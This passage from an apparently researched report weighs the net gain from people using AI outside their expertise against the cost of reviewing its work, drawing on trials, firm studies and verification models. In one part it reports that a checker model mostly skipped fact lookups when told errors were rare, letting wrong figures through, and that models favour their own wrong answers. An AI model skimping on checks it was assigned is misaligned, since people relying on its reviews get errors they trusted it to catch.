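| Work | One written assessment per patient | Up to eight weeks of practical tasks |
| Main outcome | A subspecialist's preference | Completing all three core tasks |

Differences in outcome measures may explain much of the contrast. A subspecialist comparing two assessments can give credit for a single useful addition, such as a reminder to screen relatives, whereas a novice in the laboratory who did almost everything right still failed if her last sample missed the standard. If experts had compared the novices' written plans instead, AI might have appeared to help much more. If O'Sullivan and colleagues had tracked patients' health for years, the benefit of AMIE might have been too small to detect.

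A fairer test of how distance from a worker's own expertise matters would give the same laboratory tasks and the same AI to novices and to trained biologists from a neighbouring field. If the biologists gained more from the AI, a likely reason would be that they could better judge its advice. Comparing written instructions with video or live coaching would then show how much of the remaining difficulty came from manual skill.

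Both trials also used models that companies have since replaced. In a METR (2026) article, one of the laboratory researchers points out that four leading models came out during the trial. He adds that such a trial measures how well people use a model as well as what the model can do, so it may underestimate what novices could achieve with more practice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also need a different interface, such as augmented reality that could show them a technique while they work.

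## What firms see over months: wider roles and more review

Most of the experiments ended once a grader had scored the participant's answer. At a firm, a marketer's analysis goes into a budget, and a designer's code goes into a product that engineers have to maintain. Few researchers have tracked how work done outside someone's expertise holds up once it is in use. Most of the longer-term evidence concerns AI users in general, many of them specialists doing their own jobs. The evidence that these users produce more is stronger than the evidence that their work is good.

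### Designers write code and engineers finish it

The closest look at outsiders inside a firm comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed staff two days a week and interviewed about forty people from several departments, including engineering, product and design. They published early findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. They studied AI users in general, including outsiders and the specialists who dealt with the outsiders' work.

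Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Employees also attempted work they would once have postponed, avoided or given to someone else. AI filled gaps in their knowledge and gave them quick feedback, so they felt able to try. These attempts gradually widened their jobs. Ranganathan and Ye think employees absorbed some work the company might otherwise have hired people to do.

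Some of the resulting work fell to the engineers, who reviewed and corrected code that colleagues had produced with AI, coached those colleagues, and finished incomplete *pull requests* (sets of code changes proposed for a shared program). Much of this help took place in chat messages and quick conversations at someone's desk, so it wouldn't appear in a record of formal code reviews.

According to disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026), employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) quotes a passage about people who kept several tasks going at once, for example by writing code by hand while AI produced an alternative version.

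Whether the company gained from the wider roles depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose an engineer spends two hours repairing a designer's feature that would have taken the engineer five hours to build. The firm saves three hours of the engineer's time but uses some of the designer's. If nobody would have built the feature otherwise, the two hours are extra work, and the feature has to be worth at least that much. Ranganathan and Ye describe the extra review but do not calculate the net gain or loss. They studied a single firm and had no comparison group. Its product managers and designers were probably adjacent outsiders, used to working with software and with engineers nearby.

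### Building what nobody would have built

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its AI system, Claude. Most of the evidence concerns AI users in general, but a few of the people it describes worked far outside their own field. A former airport operations manager built software that tracks vehicles, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a program that monitors filtration rates and learned only from Claude that the language was called Python.

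Without AI, these two people would probably have had no such software, so the gross gain could be large. The net gain depends partly on who maintains the programs. If the plant replaces a sensor and the filtration program starts to misread it, the inspector can ask Claude to repair the program but may not notice the problem. An operations director at a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the costs.

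Employees may also hide some of the gain from their employers. One executive discovered that staff did not want to say AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. 虎嗅网 reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs, and only 7 percent directly benefited employees.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits if employers believe AI makes their staff more capable. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that all the companies were Anthropic's customers and that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. A firm that had tried Claude and dropped it would not be among them. Still, the interviews include several complaints about AI-assisted work, which a purely promotional report would probably have left out.

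In an earlier study of its own staff, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Most participants specialised in software or AI research, but many described working just outside their specialty. Researchers built charts and other visual displays, and backend engineers, who work on the parts of a program that users do not see, built user interfaces. When one backend engineer showed the company's designers a complex interface, the designers were surprised that an engineer had made it, and the engineer credited Claude.

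The analysis of sessions also covered employees outside the technical teams, who are closer to the outsiders in the experiments. Fixing problems, such as network faults, made up 51.5 percent of their Claude Code use, and data science made up 12.7 percent. According to 凤凰网's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), one salesperson in a later internal study described building a data dashboard in three or four hours, a job that had been completely beyond his abilities.

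The engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, and estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of that Claude-assisted work without it. If both averages refer to shares of working time, about 16 percent of all their work was additional work of this kind. It included dashboards, small tools, extra tests and documentation, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand.

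The time this work would have taken by hand overstates the gain, because much of it had not seemed worth doing without AI. That is not always true for people working outside their expertise. The salesperson may have badly needed his dashboard but gone without it because he could not build it and no engineer was free. The 27 percent figure includes both kinds of work, and Anthropic did not measure the value of either.

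These figures are also self-reports from people who knew their employer would see their answers. About half had responded to posts in internal chat channels, and the rest had replied to direct messages, which had a 31 percent response rate. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. Respondents estimated that Claude raised their productivity by 50 percent, but such estimates proved unreliable in METR's early-2025 trial.

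### Checking work outside one's specialty

Anthropic's engineers disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their expertise. Some used it for unfamiliar work because it saved them the most effort there, while others kept to familiar work because they could check the result. Several gave it unfamiliar tasks that were simple or easy to verify. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

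More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work. Most reported saving time, but some spent much longer on certain kinds of task when they used Claude. They said they had to debug and clean up its code and understand a program they had not written.

Some also asked their colleagues fewer questions. One estimated now taking 80 to 90 percent of questions to Claude. This saves colleagues' time, but it may also remove an informal check. For example, an engineer who asked a database specialist how to write a query might also have learned that it was the wrong query.

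By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff were delegating far more work to agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting three agents running for the same hour as three hours. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted the new tools. This study also covers AI users in general at a company that sells the product.

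Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Nobody has to read every line an agent writes, so this figure doesn't measure how long they spent checking. Employees instead built tools that showed what their agents were doing, and spent time monitoring the agents. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much work the agents can do.

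*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Some of those agents may have needed only a simple answer or permission to continue, so the percentage doesn't measure how much time people spent checking the agents' work. But it suggests that a faster agent would save little time unless it also needed people less often.

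### Twice as many code changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changed as AI-written code increased at a medium-sized business software company. Their paper, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They observed AI users in general, nearly all of them professional programmers doing their own jobs.

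In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The average number submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes among colleagues in the same months. They estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even the lower estimate is uncertain.

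The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request, excluding staff time.

The 42 managers are the group in these data most like workers outside their own expertise. Adopting AI was associated with an 86 percent increase in their pull requests, compared with 27 to 42 percent in the other job grades. He et al. suggest that AI helped managers who had written little code to contribute more. But many software managers are former engineers, and the researchers do not report the quality of the managers' code separately.

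The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. To keep up, it had AI systems review much of the code. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The table applies the researchers' approximate percentages to the larger volume:

| What happened to the pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
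|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed them and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved them without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed them | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. The researchers report that the load per reviewer doubled, but they seem to have divided all pull requests by the number of reviewers, including those that only an AI reviewed. If only pull requests reviewed by a person are counted, each reviewer's load rose by about 60 percent. Nearly all of that increase came from approvals without a comment. The records do not show whether those reviewers read carefully and found no problems or did not read the pull requests at all.

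AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. This figure measures waiting time. The researchers did not measure how long reviewers worked on each pull request, so their data cannot show whether review cancelled the time that AI saved.

People new to a piece of code do not necessarily get a stricter review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 67.5 percent of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Without AI, the pattern was reversed. These contributors were developers working with unfamiliar code,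 not people from another occupation, and they may have chosen smaller or safer changes.

### What a steady revert rate leaves out

He and colleagues checked whether so much less human review let more faulty code through by tracking *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of the study, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts don't capture several kinds of harm.

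The number of failures can grow even when the failure rate stays the same. A firm that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 has a revert rate of 2 percent. If it later merges 2,000 and reverts 40, the rate is the same, but people have to find and undo twice as many bad changes. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer at this company rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

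Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change that caused it. When fewer people read the code, some faults may stay hidden until a customer complains or an attacker finds them. Other faults never cause a visible failure. For example, code that works but is hard to understand slows every later change, but nobody reverts it for that reason.

Developers can also fix a faulty change by adding a new one, without removing the original. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, a faster rise than for pull requests overall. Without records from the company's bug tracker, the researchers could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. Within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a pull request for a new feature. This is mildly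 reassuring, but the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-written change.

A revert rate would be even less informative about the inspector's filtration program. If nobody else works on it, no colleague is likely to review it or revert a bad change, so its revert rate could be zero even if the program had been wrong since the first day.

### More code than finished software

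A change that survives review may still add little to what a firm delivers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several stages of production. They too studied AI users in general, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier.

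The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure of output | With AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
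| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

The researchers emphasise the 180 percent increase in commits, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The percentage gain is therefore six times as large when measured by commits rather than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Someone has to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish. If the amount of code grows and the human effort does not, output at the next stage grows by the factor

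[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here A is the growth in output at the earlier stage, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise output at the next stage by only 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than 26 percent.

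The researchers inferred a human bottleneck from the way the gains shrank between stages. They did not observe the review load directly, as He and colleagues did by counting pull requests and reviewers. Other causes could also contribute to the shrinking gains. An agent may write longer code or save its work more often for the same feature, which would inflate the early measures. Many useful projects never publish a formal release, and some releases may come later.

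They also found more new apps in the main online marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. A larger share of the new apps attracted hardly any users. Either many of them were not very good, or people had not found them yet.

These results provide little evidence about outsiders. The researchers left out Replit and Lovable, tools aimed mainly at non-developers, and their data did not cover software that firms build for internal use. The salesperson's dashboard would not have counted as a release or an app, although it may have been useful to him every day.

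### Passing the work to a colleague

Someone also has to read the reports, slides and emails, which usually get no formal review first. People Anthropic interviewed used the term "Claude grenade" for AI-written text that a heavy user sends to others, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. 虎嗅网 reports that at one company, employees used Claude to email the entire staff until a colleague announced that they would not read AI emails. At another, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions.

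In September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online to estimate the cost of such work. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines workslop as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and on average they estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received. Fifty-three percent admitted to sending it at least some of the time.

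The survey covers people who receive work from AI users in general. The published results do not show whether the senders were working outside their own expertise. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of the workslop came from colleagues at the same level, 18 percent from people the recipient managed, and 16 percent from managers.

Recipients estimated that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case. From these estimates and reported salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people with 40 percent affected, that comes to about $9 million a year.

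The cost that AI adds is probably much smaller, because people also have to read, question and correct bad work that a colleague wrote without AI. AB magazine quotes an estimate that the nearly two hours is only about 20 minutes more than the task would have taken if the sender had not used AI. If only those 20 minutes count, the monthly cost falls from $186 to about $32, and the yearly cost for the large company from $9 million to about $1.5 million.

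Even the 20 minutes is a guess, because recipients cannot know how good a colleague's work would have been without AI. They may also have blamed AI for bad work a person wrote, or not noticed that AI had helped with good work. The definition includes only work that fails, so the survey cannot show how often AI-assisted work saves the recipient time. BetterUp also has a commercial reason to draw attention to problems between colleagues, since it sells coaching meant to improve how people work.

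## How checking and errors change the net gain

A firm can compare an outsider's saving with the cost of review and mistakes by putting all three into minutes of the outsider's time:

N = S − wR − pC

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Minutes the outsider saves by using AI | 65 |
| w | The reviewer's pay, divided by the outsider's | 1.5 |
| R | Minutes the reviewer spends checking | 20 |
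| p | Probability that a costly error gets past the review | 0.1 |
| C | Cost of such an error, in minutes of the outsider's time | 90 |
| N | Net gain in minutes | 26 |

In this illustrative example, the time saved is the difference between the average writing times that Rand gives for all three IG groups combined, 87 minutes without AI and 22 with it. The other numbers are invented. The reviewer earns 1.5 times as much as the outsider, so 20 minutes of review cost as much as 30 minutes of the outsider's time. One article in ten still contains an error that takes the reviewer 60 minutes to repair. Each repair costs as much as 90 minutes of the outsider's time, or an average of 9 minutes per article.

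N = 65 − (1.5 × 20) − (0.1 × 90) = 65 − 30 − 9 = 26 minutes

Checking and repair use up 60 percent of the gross gain. The net gain falls to zero if the review takes (65 − 9) / 1.5, or about 37 minutes. Even a review that caught every error would have to take less than 43 minutes to leave any net gain.

R and p should include only the review and errors that AI adds. The technologists at IG got about the same grade with AI as without it, so an analyst might have needed 20 minutes to check their work either way. If errors were also equally common with and without AI, the net gain would be the full 65 minutes.

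The pay ratio can understate the value of a reviewer's time. If an analyst delays more valuable work to check an article, w should reflect the value of that work. In the example, the gain disappears once a minute of the reviewer's time is worth 2.5 minutes of the outsider's. Reviewers can quickly become scarce, as at the software company where code changes tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only 50%.

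The time lost to a missed error is usually the hardest number to estimate, so it helps to calculate how much could be lost before the gain disappears. In the example, the limit is 350 minutes, or just under four hours of the reviewer's work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, did the same calculation for the BCG brand case, where consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong more often. GPT-4 was worth using there only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

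### What would have happened otherwise

The 26-minute gain applies only if the same outsider would have written the article without AI. With AI, the article takes 22 minutes of writing, 30 of review and 9 of expected repair, or 61 in total. The table compares this with other ways of doing the work. For simplicity, we assume that a specialist writes as fast as the average participant and that the alternatives need no review or repair.

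| Alternative | Cost of the alternative | Net gain from the outsider with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider writes without AI | 87 | 26 |
| A specialist writes without AI | 130.5 | 69.5 |
| A specialist writes with AI | 33 | −28 |
| Nobody writes the article | 0 | the article's value minus 61 |

An outsider with AI can therefore look very productive compared with the old way of working and still be the wrong person for the job. If the review took 25 minutes, the specialist would spend longer checking the article than the 22 minutes they would need to write it with AI, and the firm would use up the outsider's time as well.

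Review can be slow even for people checking work in their own field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, according to Lijo. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. An expert who reviewed each draft and redid the unsatisfactory ones would have worked only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Drafts from current models would need far less redoing. But even with a perfect and instant model, the expert could work no more than 3.7 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

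The comparison changes again when no specialist is available. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the economists Autor and Thompson suggest that nurses using AI could bring sophisticated diagnosis to rural communities that struggle to attract specialists. Patients there may otherwise face a long journey or get no diagnosis, so even imperfect help could be worth a lot. But there is probably no specialist to check the nurses' work either, in which case R is zero, p is higher, and C may include permanent harm to a patient.

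### Handover and waiting

Handing work over also takes time. Suppose the outsider spends six minutes explaining the article and answering comments, and the reviewer spends four minutes reading the brief. Together these equal 6 + (1.5 × 4) = 12 minutes of the outsider's time, which reduces the net gain from 26 minutes to 14.

Waiting for a reviewer uses no labour if the outsider can do something else in the meantime, but the delay can make the work less valuable. A two-day wait for an analyst is acceptable for an introduction to buying shares, but it would make an article about this morning's interest-rate decision out of date. The firm should subtract any value lost to the delay from the net gain.

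Giving the whole job to a specialist also involves a handover. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses, which employees usually file themselves because only the traveller knows why each cost arose. In the IG example, if the outsider and the specialist each spent ten minutes on a briefing, the specialist's article would come to 58 minutes instead of 33. The outsider's would come to 73 with its own handover, so the specialist's total would still be lower, but by 15 minutes instead of 28. If the briefing took each of them half an hour, the outsider's total would be lower. The marketer with her customer file could easily be in that position, because she knows things about the customers that an analyst would have to ask her.

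### How long to check

A longer review should catch more errors, so p depends on R. Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of missing it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check misses 37 percent of errors and a ten-minute check misses 14 percent.

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save. In Lijo's model, this happens when the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error has fallen to

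κ / (c − r)

where c is the cost of an error that gets through and r is the cost of repairing one found during the review. Suppose that κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and r is 10. The reviewer should then stop when the chance of a remaining error is 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, that takes about 12 minutes. If a better model reduces the share to 1 percent, it takes less than one minute.

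In both cases, 0.85 percent of finished documents contain an error. The better model saves the reviewer time, but finished documents become more accurate only when drafts are so good that checking them is no longer worthwhile.

That result depends on errors staying equally easy to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) describes tests in which AI models checked one another's answers. Weak models often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch. Suppose a new model makes errors in 2 percent of drafts instead of 10, but each error takes ten minutes to find instead of five. By Lijo's formula, the reviewer should let errors through in 1.7 percent of documents, twice as many as before. The new model would still be worth using, because the expected time lost to checking, repair and missed errors would fall from about 18 minutes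 per document to 12.

Lijo also assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the error, but outsiders often won't. The designers who had an agent build an attrition model could have reread their notebooks for a week without seeing why the accuracy figure was meaningless. When an outsider lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, extra checking takes more time and leaves p unchanged.

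### When checking is cheap

Someone working outside her expertise can check AI-written code quickly, without understanding it, when she can compare its results with something reliable that the AI did not produce. If AI repairs the form on a marketer's website, she can fill it in and see whether her message arrives. If it combines a year of sales records, she can compare the total with the one in the company's accounts. If it changes a program, she can run tests that an engineer wrote earlier.

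A check's independence matters more than how technical it looks. No outside record supported the accuracy figure in the attrition task, although it looked like a test result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that in AI code review, a reviewer without a separate statement of what the program should do can only check the code against itself.

Inexpensive checks also miss many errors. A sales total can match even when some sales are in the wrong month. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), an inexpensive automatic checker tested the intermediate claims in AI models' reasoning. It found a problem in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model, so at least 28 percent of each model's wrong answers passed.

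In experiments reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and AI models found missing steps harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts. A reader notices a missing step only if she knows that it belongs there.

A specialist can sometimes supply that knowledge in advance, for example by writing a checklist that covers whether an IG article invites readers to open an account. If the checklist took two hours to write and saved ten minutes of review per article, it would make up that time after twelve articles. But a checklist cannot easily cover whether the tone suits the readers or whether a statistical method suits the question, and checking those things takes much the same expertise as doing the work well.

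### Can a second AI do the checking?

An AI checker uses almost no human time, so it can be worthwhile even if it misses many errors. In the IG example, replacing the 20-minute human review with an AI check that takes no human time would leave a net gain of 65 − 90p minutes, where p is the share of articles that go out with an error that wastes 90 minutes. The gain is more than 26 minutes as long as p is below 43 percent.

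The human review becomes the better option when missed errors cost much more. If each one cost ten times as much, the AI check would beat the human review only if fewer than about 13 percent of articles went out with a missed error. There would be a net gain only if that share was below about 7 percent.

How many errors get through depends on whether the two AI systems make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

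p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the share accepted by both is 0.5 percent. If the second model accepts only false claims that the first also accepts, the share is 5 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.5 percent, or about five times the share for unrelated errors.

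Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with openly available weights, using signals inside the models to determine which claims each accepted. By one method, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent, and by another method it was slightly higher. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a more accurate checker from the same company could be the better choice. The models judged short, fixed claims, and their errors may overlap more when one model checks another's writing.

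*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even without being told which model had written each answer. This is a reason for an outsider not to rely on the model that wrote her analysis to approve it.

Access to an independent source makes an AI checker much more useful if it consults the source. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a planted wrong figure. The model could look up the true figures in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked every brief and no wrong figure got through.

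When told that only 3 percent of briefs contained an error, Sonnet usually checked nothing, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times given in the instructions, skipping checks saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm. Sonnet corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so the failures came entirely from not checking. Adding a warning to treat the 3 percent figure as unverified hardly helped.

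This is encouraging for an outsider whose work consists of facts that a second AI can look up. She still has to make sure that it looks them up, and she may not know how often the first AI is wrong. A second AI is less dependable at judging whether an analysis makes sense, because there may be no source to consult.

### Verification as the scarce resource

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will limit how much the economy gains from AI. They write the cost of verifying a task as

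cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out from the outcome whether the work was right. It can be milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues treat the delay as a cost because someone remains responsible for any undiscovered error. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can often foresee the result without waiting.

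The formula helps explain why an outsider is seldom the cheapest person to check her own work. She may earn less than the specialist, but she has almost no experience with the task, which makes her checks very expensive. The most experienced specialist may not be the cheapest either. If one reviewer has twice as much experience as another but earns 2.8 times as much, each of her checks costs about 40 percent more.

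Catalini and colleagues assume that the amount of work AI can do grows with computing power, while checking that work depends on human time and on experience that people gain slowly by doing the work themselves. They also expect AI to take over the routine tasks that junior staff learn from, which would leave fewer experienced reviewers later. People who use AI outside their own field could worsen this shortage if they take on simple analyses that a junior analyst would otherwise have done.

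The strongest objection is that firms may not need to check most AI work. Checking is scarce partly by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary production once a machine can do it. If software took over nearly all checking, the remainder would still be scarce in their model but might no longer hold back the economy much.

Lijo's experiment contains an example of unnecessary review. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 financial briefs. At the costs Lijo had set, checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error, and about 67 briefs in a row without an error would have been enough to show that the rate was lower. Having Sonnet review Haiku's briefs improved nothing and cost more than twice as much as having Sonnet write them alone.

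This objection is strong for work that a firm repeats often, but weaker for much of the work outsiders do. A marketer who analyses customer data twice a year would need decades to collect 67 results, and a specialist would have to check every one. A firm could pool results from many employees, but only if their tasks were similar enough for one person's results to help predict another's.

Autor and Thompson ask how automation changes the value of expertise in the work that remains. If a machine takes over the hardest part of an occupation, less-trained people can enter it, so employment rises and pay falls. If the machine takes over the easy part, fewer people qualify for the remaining work and their pay rises.

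They found this pattern in American data on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. Computers took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose pay rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as calculating prices. Their pay fell by 13 percent and their numbers rose by 175 percent.

The theory makes three main assumptions. Expertise can be ranked on a single scale, and a worker can do every task at or below her own level. Everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more.

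The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. Nobody has to recalculate the prices in a reliable inventory system, but an analyst may still have to check an AI-written article before publication, and that takes expertise. A single ladder of expertise also describes outsiders poorly, because a software engineer has different skills from a web analyst rather than a lower level of the same skills.

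The theory still works if checking counts as one of the remaining tasks. If a simple test can check the work, outsiders can take it on, and specialists' pay should fall. If checking needs a specialist, AI removes the easier part of her job and leaves the harder part, so her pay should rise. The reviewer's relative pay, w, may therefore change as more outsiders use AI. In the IG example, a rise in w from 1.5 to 2.5 would be enough to eliminate the net gain.
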